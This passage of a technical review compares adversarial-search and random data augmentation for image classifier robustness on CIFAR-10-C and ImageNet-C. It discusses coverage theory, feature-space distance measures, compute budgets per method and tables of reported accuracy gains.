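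Testing the adversary directly on CIFAR-10 would take little compute. Trying all 544 waves on 100 images requires 54,400 forward passes, roughly as many as one pass through the training set. One could do this after each epoch and draw the most damaging waves more often, with ordinary AugSVF as the random control. Any improvement in corruption accuracy would probably be small, because after random training the worst wave of length 2 causes only 15% error, compared with 9% for the average wave.

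## Whether training augmentations cover the test corruptions

Training on altered images can prepare a classifier for fog or JPEG compression if the alterations include those corruptions or similar ones. Calian and colleagues state this coverage as a precise assumption and use it to analyse both random and worst-case training.

### The coverage assumption

Let $\phi$ be the parameters of a corruption and $c_\phi(x)$ the image it makes from $x$. Future corruptions follow an unknown distribution $\alpha$ over $\phi$, and the training alterations follow a known distribution $\beta$. Calian and colleagues require two things of $\beta$:

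1. Anything that can happen later can also happen in training. For every set $W$ of corruptions, if $\alpha(W)>0$ then $\beta(W)>0$.
2. No training alteration changes the correct label. Rotating handwritten digits by 180 degrees would break this condition, because a 6 becomes a 9.

The first condition does not require training to produce a corruption as often as it will occur in the future. A training distribution that produces fog once in a million images satisfies the condition, even if fog makes up a tenth of future corruptions.

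The proof also assumes two classes and that some setting $\theta^*$ of the classifier's weights labels every image correctly. Random training, here an idealised DeepAugment, picks the weights with the lowest average loss on randomly altered images. The alterations preserve labels, so $\theta^*$ also classifies the altered images correctly, and zero error is achievable. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the learned classifier's expected error under $\beta$ goes to zero. Any corruptions it still gets wrong have zero probability under $\beta$, and by the first condition they have zero probability under $\alpha$ too.

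Idealised AdA, a form of worst-case training, minimises the highest loss that any alteration in $\beta$'s range can cause on each image. $\theta^*$ again achieves zero worst-case loss, and the range includes the future corruptions. According to this theory, searching for the worst alteration therefore has no advantage in the limit when coverage is exact.

With limited data, frequency matters. If no corruption is more than $k$ times as common under $\alpha$ as under $\beta$, then

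$$\text{future error}\;\le\;k\times\text{training-distribution error}.$$

Suppose fog makes up 10% of future corruptions but only 0.01% of training alterations, so $k$ is at least 1,000. A classifier that misclassifies every foggy image and no others has an error of 0.01% under the training distribution $\beta$ and 10% on the future corruptions. Random augmentation adds fog to about one training image in 10,000, while an adversary that finds fog can add it to every image.

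In an appendix, Calian and colleagues make a similar argument for the search. They argue that AdA minimises an upper bound on the average loss over covered corruptions, while DeepAugment minimises a substitute that is only as good as the match between $\beta$ and $\alpha$. This argument holds only if the search finds the true maximum. Ten gradient steps may stop well short of it, so the loss they reach is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

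### Inexact coverage

Real augmentations rarely meet both conditions. Gaussian noise, for example, can produce an image arbitrarily close to any other, including a foggy version of the original, but the probability is too small for this to happen in practice. For the same reason, it can turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, which violates the second condition.

The relaxed version sets aside a small share $\gamma$ of images that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a slight change could alter their label. It then considers only a set $\Phi_1$ of corruptions that are safe for all the other images and that training covers. With unlimited data, the error on future corruptions is at most

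$$\gamma+1-\alpha(\Phi_1).$$

If 2% of images are too close to the boundary and $\Phi_1$ includes 90% of future corruptions, the error bound is 12%, because it counts every uncovered case as a mistake.

Calian and colleagues state this bound only for worst-case training, but it also applies to random training on the same images and alterations, so it isn't a reason to prefer the worst-case search. The proof requires the error on the covered part to go to zero and the error elsewhere to be at most 100%, and random training meets both requirements.

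Outside these assumptions, the search could do worse than random draws, because it tends to select alterations that destroy the object. Enlarging the allowed set to cover more corruptions is therefore riskier with a search than with random draws.

### The reconstruction test

Calian and colleagues also tested how well EDSR and CAE, two of the image-to-image networks that AdA uses, can imitate the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They took 640 clean images and their corrupted versions. For each pair, they adjusted the network's weights for 50 steps to turn the clean image into the corrupted one, with a small penalty on large weight changes. They scored the result by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the corrupted image, where 1 means the images are identical.

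The average score was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. Both networks imitated most corruptions well, but not brightness and snow. CAE was better at some weather effects, such as fog and frost, while EDSR was better at most other corruptions.

This is weaker evidence of coverage than it looks. EDSR has over 400 times as many weights as a CIFAR-10 image has values, so fitting it separately to each image allows a lot of freedom. The fit also has no hard limit on weight changes, unlike AdA's training, and it uses the corrupted image as its target, which is never available when weights are drawn at random or chosen adversarially. The test therefore shows only what the networks can produce, whether or not they do so in training. Failed fits are also inconclusive, because 50 small steps may be too few to reach a large change in brightness.

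The accuracy results don't follow the reconstruction scores closely either. AdA with EDSR cut the error on snow from 24.1% to 12.9%, although EDSR reproduces snow badly. That 46% reduction is close to the 47% reduction in average error over all corruptions, so a network evidently doesn't need to reproduce a corruption for training with it to help. Impulse noise improved least, from 39.5% to 31.7%, although it is not one of the two corruptions the networks missed. CAE reproduces most of the benchmark, yet training with it alone barely reduced the average error, so the ability to reproduce corruptions is evidently not sufficient either.

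The same test could be run on random augmentations. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that includes the work on PRIME, proposes adjusting PRIME's random filters, displacements and colour changes to bring an image as close as possible to its corrupted version. Running both tests with the same similarity measure would show whether AdA's generators can closely approximate corruptions that a good random method can't.

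### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measure coverage by similarity instead of exact overlap. They start with a classifier trained without special augmentation and use its last hidden layer to describe each image as a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. An alteration $t$ is then described by the average shift it causes over a sample of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

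Their minimal sample distance is the distance from the average instance of a corruption to the *closest* of many sampled augmentations:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

If three sampled augmentations lie at distances 9, 7 and 1 from motion blur, the minimal sample distance is 1. Taking the minimum makes sense because a classifier seems to need only a few similar training examples. In a small experiment that trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

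In the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine image operations. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error across the subsets, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

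Larger subsets of augmentations might do better just because they are more varied, which would also tend to bring the closest augmentation nearer to the test corruption. But individual operations help with specific corruptions. Solarising, which inverts bright pixels, brings training closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur. Sideways shifts bring it closer to motion blur, because averaging several shifted copies of a picture gives something like a blur, but they don't bring it closer to impulse noise.

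The similarity of training alterations to the test corruptions also seems to matter more than their frequency. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix alterations, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained on fixed subsets without the consistency loss. About 1,000 random alterations did as well as the 5 million that normal training would use. Training on only the closest alterations improved accuracy by about one point, while using only the most distant ones reduced it by about five.

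This suggests a limit on what a search over AugMix's outputs can gain. The selection used the test corruptions, which an adversarial search has no access to, and still gained only about a point. AugMax's lead over AugMix on the same type of network was 0.93 points when both used the same normalisation. The limit isn't strict, because AugMax also adapts to the classifier during training. But a search that concentrates on alterations unlike the test corruptions can apparently reduce robustness by more than a well-targeted search can improve it.

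### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If augmentations score well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions that are different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet separately, selected the ten least similar to the existing ones. They chose the severities so that a network with standard training had about the same error on the old and new sets, and fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation's performance. The new sets, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, include checkerboards, sparkles and ripples.

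The table shows plain average errors for ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The last column leaves out blue noise, for reasons explained below. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of an image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | C-bar without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
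| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% | 55.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% |

Every augmentation does worse on the new set, and the ranking changes. Patch Gaussian nearly ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but is the worst of the seven augmentations on ImageNet-C-bar. On the CIFAR-10 sets, AutoAugment overtakes Patch Gaussian, whose error rises from 17.0% to 23.8% while AutoAugment's rises only from 19.4% to 21.0%. AugMix has the lowest error on both CIFAR-10 sets, but its error rises from 11.1% to 16.0%.

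Five other networks, which owe their robustness mainly to their design or to extra training data, did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions, so these aren't simply harder. But similarity between augmentations and corruptions can't fully explain the drops, because networks trained on stylised images also did worse on the new set, and those images don't look much like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylising mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in the new set.

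ANT, the only worst-case method in this comparison, goes from slightly ahead of AugMix to 1.5 points behind. Most of its remaining improvement comes from blue noise, where its error is 35.8%, compared with 68.6% for standard training. Mintun and colleagues admit that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that the large distance they measured for it may be a failure of their method. On the other nine corruptions, ANT improves on standard training by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.0 for AugMix and 4.4 for DeepAugment.

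ANT's searched noise therefore seems to make a network more robust mainly to other noise. The search may not be the reason for this narrow benefit, since Patch Gaussian, which draws its noise at random, improves by only 0.3 points on the same nine corruptions. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-50 trained on tuned Gaussian noise, which would be the proper control. The ANT and DeepAugment figures also each come from one previously published network with different training settings, while the others are averages over five runs.

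This comparison did not include AugMax or AdA. Calian and colleagues report no results for AdA on the new sets, and Wang and colleagues tested AugMax's robustness to corruptions only on the four standard sets. Both methods' gains on the standard sets could therefore partly reflect similarity between their augmentations and the test corruptions, as ANT's did.

### Posterising and JPEG compression

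Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, which AugMix uses in training, looks much like JPEG compression. Posterising turns smooth areas into flat patches with hard edges, and strong compression has a similar effect.

The resemblance between posterising and JPEG compression may not explain AugMix's success on JPEG images. Rusak and colleagues measured 53% accuracy on these images for a standard ResNet-50 and 60% for AugMix, but networks trained on tuned Gaussian noise or with ANT reached 62% without training on posterised images. JPEG compression is also one of the three corruptions for which Mintun's distance predicts error poorly. Half of the 512 subsets in Mintun's experiment include posterising, so comparing them with the rest would measure its effect on JPEG accuracy.

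Solarising and sideways shifts are clearer cases of overlap, since the distance does predict error on impulse noise and motion blur. Noise in patches also resembles frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels. Banning every augmentation that resembles a test corruption would leave very few to train with, and such resemblance is useful in practice. It is a problem only when researchers take a high score as evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

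Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend using one set of corruptions for tuning and a dissimilar set for the final test. The benchmark's four spare corruptions are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose. Speckle noise, for instance, is close to the three noise corruptions in the test.

### Wider coverage or different weights

A search can't widen coverage in the strict sense when the random control draws from the whole of the same allowed set. AugMax is the simplest example. Its search only makes some mixtures more common, because AugMix could in principle draw any mixing weights that the search finds.

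The distinction between coverage and search matters much less in a large search space. AdA's random and searched weight changes have the same limits, so in principle they cover the same images. But no feasible number of small random changes would include the ones that gradient ascent finds, so the search widened the range of images that the classifier saw.

Mintun's distance can separate the two effects, because it uses a finite sample of alterations instead of everything that is theoretically possible. An experiment could work like this:

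1. Train a classifier with the search and save every alteration the search finds.
2. Draw the same number of random alterations from the same allowed set.
3. Sort the searched alterations into those about as close to a random draw as random draws are to each other, and those with no close match.
4. Train new classifiers without a search, one on equal numbers from each group and one on the random draws.

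If the alterations with close matches outperform the random draws, the search helps by using familiar alterations more often. If only the unmatched ones do, it helps by widening coverage. If neither group does, the benefit probably depends on choosing alterations for a particular image or for the classifier's current weaknesses, which saved alterations can't reproduce. Testing all classifiers on the standard corruptions and the C-bar sets would show whether any wider coverage extends beyond the usual benchmark.

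The distance is measured in a trained classifier's features, so an alteration found by gradient ascent may produce a large shift while hardly changing what a person sees, and would then look like new coverage. Averaging the shift over many images reduces this problem for alterations tailored to a single image. Repeating the measurement with a different kind of network would be a further check.

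## Whether the search beats random augmentation at equal compute

A search can find alterations that random draws miss, but it uses computing time that random augmentation could also use. On ImageNet, AugMax takes about 41 hours longer than AugMix on one GPU and is 0.4 percentage points more accurate on corrupted images. This supports searching only if AugMix couldn't match that accuracy given the same extra time.

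### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives random augmentation the same image operations, network, normalisation, loss, tuning effort and total compute as the search. Several of these factors can change the score more than the search does.

The weight $\lambda$ of the consistency loss is one example. Wang and colleagues trained AugMax on CIFAR-10 and measured corruption accuracies of 88.89% at $\lambda=1$, 90.67% at $\lambda=10$ and 90.30% at $\lambda=15$. The difference between the first two is almost twice the 0.93 points that AugMax gains over AugMix when both use DuBIN.

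Part of AdA's large improvement on standard training comes from a weak starting point. Calian and colleagues used one recipe for all their CIFAR-10 networks, but a shared recipe doesn't guarantee a well-trained control. Their standard ResNet-50 classified only 91.17% of clean images correctly, while the smaller ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained reached 95.56%. On CIFAR-10-C, Calian and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 had an error of 29.37%, compared with 25.80% for another standard ResNet-50 that they quote from earlier work.

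Equal compute is the condition papers most often leave out. They usually train with the search and with random augmentation for the same number of epochs, but an epoch with the search takes longer.

### Passes per training image

One way to compare compute is to count forward-backward passes through the classifier per training image. Standard training needs one, while AugMix needs three because its consistency loss compares the original image with two altered copies.

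AugMax also needs three passes for the update, plus one for each search step. With all five steps on ImageNet, the total is eight, which agrees with the estimate by Vaish and colleagues that AugMax takes eight times the arithmetic of standard training. If the first step already fools the classifier, the total is four.

| Method | Search | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
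| AugMix | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AugMax, ImageNet | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 to 8 |
| AugMax, CIFAR | 1 to 10 | 3 | 4 to 13 |
| ANT | 1 or more (estimate) | 1 | 2 or more |
| AdA, ImageNet | 3 | 1 | 4, plus the generator |
| AdA, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 11, plus the generator |

The ANT figure assumes one generator update per classifier update. ANT also trains a new generator from scratch every third of an epoch, or about every 6,000 classifier updates at Rusak and colleagues' batch size of 70. If each new generator took 1,000 updates to train, the restarts would add about 17% of a pass per image. The noise generator itself has fewer than a thousand weights and takes little compute.

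AdA's generator takes much more compute. Each search step runs forward and backward through both the classifier and the image-to-image network, and one more forward pass produces the final image. Calian and colleagues describe the compute for both AdA and ordinary adversarial training as proportional to the number of search steps, but this leaves out the size of the image-to-image network.

EDSR has only 1.37 million weights, but as a convolutional network it applies them at every pixel. If EDSR runs at full image resolution, one forward pass takes roughly 1.4 billion multiplications at 32 × 32 pixels and 22 billion at 128 × 128. A ResNet-50 needs about 1.3 billion at the larger size. On ImageNet, the generator could therefore account for most of AdA's compute, and the table's count of four passes would greatly understate the total.

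### Measured training times

Wang and colleagues timed four methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and one NVIDIA A6000. The last column shows their times multiplied by the 90 epochs they trained for.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Relative to AugMix | Hours for 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2,669 | 0.74 | 67 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 1.00 | 91 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 1.45 | 132 |
| Adversarial training | 37,162 | 10.3 | 929 |

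AugMix could train for about 131 epochs in the time AugMax takes for 90. The learning rate, which drops after epochs 30 and 60, would then drop after epochs 44 and 87.

Training time isn't proportional to the number of passes. AugMix uses three times as many passes as standard training but takes only 1.36 times as long, perhaps because reading and decoding the photographs takes up much of a standard epoch. Adversarial training takes almost 14 times as long as standard training. That is more than would be expected from its passes if it used the usual seven steps, but the timing table doesn't give the number of steps.

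Matching by passes would therefore give AugMix a different budget. If every search ran for five steps, 90 epochs with the search would equal 240 epochs without it. If every search stopped after one step, 90 epochs would equal 120. Time is the better measure for someone paying for the hardware, but it also depends on how well each program is written. A careful study would report both time and passes.

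### Results at equal epochs

The main comparisons in the AugMax, ANT and AdA papers give the search more compute than the random control. They still show whether the search has any gain over random augmentation that the extra compute could explain.

With DuBIN in both networks, a Wide ResNet trained with AugMax beat one trained with AugMix by 0.93 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 1.33 points on CIFAR-100-C (66.35% against 65.02%). Wang and colleagues trained each version three times, and the spread between runs implies standard errors of about 0.2 and 0.4 points for the two gains, so both are probably real. But both methods trained for 200 epochs. To match AugMax's compute, counted in passes through the network, AugMix would have needed between 267 and 867 epochs.

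The 0.71-point gain on ImageNet-C in the paper's abstract comes from networks that also use DeepAugment. In those networks, replacing AugMix with AugMax and DuBIN raised accuracy on corrupted images from 45.84% to 46.55% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 65.32% to 64.43%. Without DeepAugment, the gain on corrupted images was 0.43 points. The paper reports no repeated runs for either comparison, and only the AugMax networks had DuBIN.

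ANT's Gaussian control had already stopped improving, so training it for more epochs on the same noise would probably not have helped. The unused compute could still have gone into training on more varied noise.

Extra epochs would hardly have helped AdA's random weight changes, because these barely alter the images. Extra epochs matter more when judging the 0.16 points that AdA adds to AugMix and DeepAugment on CIFAR-10. With the same number of classifier passes, training with only those two random methods could have run for 3,300 epochs instead of 300.

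### Returns from a longer search

AugMax and AdA work about as well with fewer search steps. Cutting AugMax's limit from ten steps to five lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 90.67% to 90.49%. AugMax normally stops at the first step that fools the classifier. When Wang and colleagues let it continue to the second or third such step, accuracy fell to 90.38% and 90.21%, respectively. AdA did as well with four steps as with ten.

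A search that uses far more compute can still do worse, as with Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT). PAT looks for the most damaging image within a limited perceptual distance of the original, and repeats the search five times to balance damage against distance. Calian and colleagues calculate that PAT needs up to five times as many passes as AdA for the same number of steps. The best ResNet-50 trained with PAT had an error of 23.54% on CIFAR-10-C, only 2.3 points below standard training in the same experiments, and it misclassified 17.6% of clean images.

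Using fewer search steps makes the equal-compute comparison less demanding for the search, because the random control needs less extra compute to match it. With four steps instead of ten, AdA needs five classifier passes instead of 11.

### PRIME

Better image operations can improve a random augmentation while adding almost no training time. The clearest example is PRIME, which scored about as well as AugMax on the CIFAR benchmarks.

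Modas and colleagues define its random filters as follows:

$$\omega(x)=x*(\delta+\omega').$$

Here $*$ is convolution, $\delta$ is the filter that leaves an image unchanged, and $\omega'$ is a small grid of Gaussian random numbers. The colour changes work pixel by pixel:

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1, the $\beta_n$ are Gaussian random numbers, and $K$ is about 500.

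Because $K$ is large, a colour change can prepare a network for noise. With the single term $n=101$ and $\beta=0.1$, a pixel with value 0.50 rises by 0.1, while a neighbour with value 0.51 falls by 0.1. An area that looked almost uniform becomes grainy, although the program adds no random noise to individual pixels.

Modas and colleagues measured what the filters, the colour changes and PRIME's smooth pixel displacements each contribute with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100-C, without the consistency loss:

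| Transformations | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% | 49.7% |
| Filters | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 64.1% |
| Displacements | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 53.8% |
| Colour changes | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| All three | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 68.8% |

On the full ImageNet-C, PRIME brought a ResNet-50 to a corruption accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 48.3% for AugMix and 52.6% for DeepAugment. It did this without the consistency loss, so each altered image needed only one pass through the network instead of AugMix's three. Changing the operations therefore gained 6.7 points over AugMix with fewer passes, while AugMax's search gained less than half a point with more. (The networks differ, and AugMix came from an existing trained model, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.)

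PRIME probably does well because its images resemble the test corruptions more closely. Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each corrupted version of a photograph, they found the nearest altered version, measuring distance in the features of a separate network. The average distance was 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME, compared with 25.4 for the unaltered photographs. Without mixing, the distances were 20.6 for AugMix and 10.6 for PRIME, so the operations matter more than the mixing.

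This advantage is in coverage, and it might shrink on corruptions unlike the benchmark's. The main PRIME experiments also draw every transformation at random, so they can't show whether searching over PRIME's mixing weights would help. That search would test AugMax's idea more demandingly than a search over AugMix's weaker operations.

### What random augmentation gains from more compute

Extra compute can be used to make more altered copies of each image, and the consistency loss is one way to use them. Adding this loss to PRIME raised its corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 68.8% to 71.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, corruption accuracy rose only from 89.3% to 89.8%. AugMix and AugMax already use this loss, so a matched control would have to use its extra compute for something else. With a budget of eight passes, for example, it could compare the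 original with seven altered copies instead of two.

Using several copies of each image can also help without a consistency loss. In the Adversarial AutoAugment experiments, eight standard copies together with a new learning-rate schedule lowered the error by one point, but only on clean images.

More copies also bring more variety, which Modas and colleagues tested separately from compute. They saved a fixed number of PRIME versions of each training image and shortened training so that the number of updates stayed the same:

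| Altered versions of each image | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, saved | not stated | 65% |
| 4, saved | 88.8% | 67.2% |
| New ones throughout training | 89.3% | 68.8% |

Four saved versions of each image are nearly enough on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Mintun's finding that 1,000 AugMix alterations did as well as 5 million, and suggests that more random alterations would not help AugMix much on small images. Variety still matters on the larger images, although the share of clean images also falls from half of the training set with one saved version to a fifth with four.

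AdA has no control for the effect of generating new images during training, but these figures help estimate it. On ImageNet-C, adding AdA with EDSR to AugMix and DeepAugment raised corruption accuracy by 4.2 points, but AdA makes new images for every update while DeepAugment reuses saved ones. In the PRIME experiment, new images alone added 1.6 to 3.8 points. The effect should be smaller for AdA, because AugMix was already making fresh random changes to the saved images, but it could still account for a good part of the gain.

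Compute can also go into the training procedure. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) moves the classifier's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes one extra pass and doesn't alter the images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Calian and colleagues, SAM lowered the corruption error from 29.37% to 24.59% and raised clean accuracy from 91.17% to 96.17%, but the error on noise rose from 43.0% to 49.4%. SAM is also a worst-case method, but it searches over the classifier's weights, so its gain can't come from harder training images. Calian and colleagues tried five step sizes for SAM, and the weak standard baseline probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

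Training a larger network might be a better use of a fixed compute budget than a search. With AugMix and DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues reached an mCE of 44.5 on ImageNet-C using a ResNeXt-101, compared with 53.6 for a ResNet-50. The larger network takes about four times as much arithmetic per image, the same factor by which AdA increases classifier passes on ImageNet. But the larger network also needs more compute at inference, whereas a search adds compute only during training.

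### Gains and costs by method

The next table compares each search with its nearest random control. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless marked otherwise, and a positive number means the search did better. Compute is given relative to the control. Where no training times are available, it is based on the number of passes through the classifier.

| Search and random control | Test | Gain | Cost | Problems with the comparison |
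|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax and AugMix, both with DuBIN | CIFAR-10-C | +0.9 | 1.3 to 4.3 × | Unequal compute; three seeds |
| The same | CIFAR-100-C | +1.3 | 1.3 to 4.3 × | Unequal compute; three seeds |
| AugMax and AugMix | ImageNet-C | +0.4 | 1.45 × | DuBIN in AugMax only; no repeated runs |
| ANT and Gaussian noise | ImageNet-C without noise | +0.6 | 2 × or more | No repeated runs |
| $\ell_2$ pixel search and Gaussian noise on half the images | CIFAR-10-C without noise | −0.1 | 1.6 × | Unequal compute |
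| RLAT and Gaussian noise on half the images | CIFAR-10-C without noise | +0.1 | 2.3 × | Unequal compute |
| AdA (EDSR) and random weight changes | CIFAR-10-C | +12.9 | 11 × | Control barely alters images; no repeated runs |
| AdA (EDSR) added to AugMix and DeepAugment | CIFAR-10-C | +0.2 | 11 × | No random weight changes in control; no repeated runs |
| The same | ImageNet-C, trained at 128 pixels | +4.2 | 4 × or more | Control reuses saved images; no repeated runs |
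| Searched and random corruption codes | Three held-out CIFAR-10 corruptions | +0.3 | Higher | Unequal compute |
| Adversarial and random amplitudes | CIFAR-10-C | −0.8 | 11 × | Random changes are much larger |
| Wavelet search and faint noise | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.7 mCE | About 1.5 × | Noise far too weak |
| AdvMix and RandMix | Clean face photographs | +0.9 to +3.1 | About 36 × | Control makes no choice among draws |
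| MaxUp and CutMix | Clean ImageNet | +0.3 | About 1.4 × | Possibly unequal fine-tuning |
| Adversarial AutoAugment and random policies | Clean ImageNet | +1.1 | About 1 × | No corruption test |

The search shows large gains only against weak or mismatched random controls. When the random method was already good and both networks trained on images with similarly strong augmentation, the difference on corruptions ranged from −0.1 to 1.3 points, and the search always used more compute. Adversarial AutoAugment is the only method here that was compared with random augmentation at nearly equal compute, but it was tested only on clean images.

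The missing comparison for AugMax would not take an unusual amount of hardware. It would train networks with DuBIN for 90 epochs with the search and 131 epochs without it, three times each. At the measured speeds, this would take about 790 hours on one A6000, or a little over eight days on a server with four, like the one Wang and colleagues used. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each method would multiply the time. A second control could pick the hardest of several random mixtures, to show whether using the gradient improves on selection alone.

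### Ranking on ImageNet-C

Published results for a ResNet-50 at full image size put searched and random methods close together at the top:

| Training | Search | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DAT, DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes | 50.8 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | No | 51.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | No | 53.6 |
| PRIME | No | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment | No | 60.4 |
| AugMix | No | 65.3 |
| Wavelet search | Yes | 69.0 |
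| Standard training | No | 76.7 |

DAT, which searches through VQGAN's visual words, has a half-point lead, but a different training setup can change results by three or four points. Adding DAT to DeepAugment and AugMix lowers mCE by a little under three points, and replacing AugMix with PRIME, the other top method, lowers it by a little over two. PRIME changes the random operations and DAT adds a search, so combining them could show whether the gains add up.

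ANT's best version, with stylised images, reached a corruption accuracy of 52.6%, the same as DeepAugment alone and below PRIME's 55.0%. AdA's best mCE of 62.9 isn't comparable with these results because its networks trained on smaller images.

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training on pixels performed about as well as AugMix in 2021. Calian and colleagues quoted an error of 12.32% from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, for the best network trained against pixel attacks, which had also used extra training data. Their own ResNet-50 with AugMix had an error of 12.26% without the extra data. In 2026, *S²-FracMix* reported that AdAutoMix beat AutoMix by 0.69 points, but that comparison lacks a purely random control because AutoMix learns how to mix its images.
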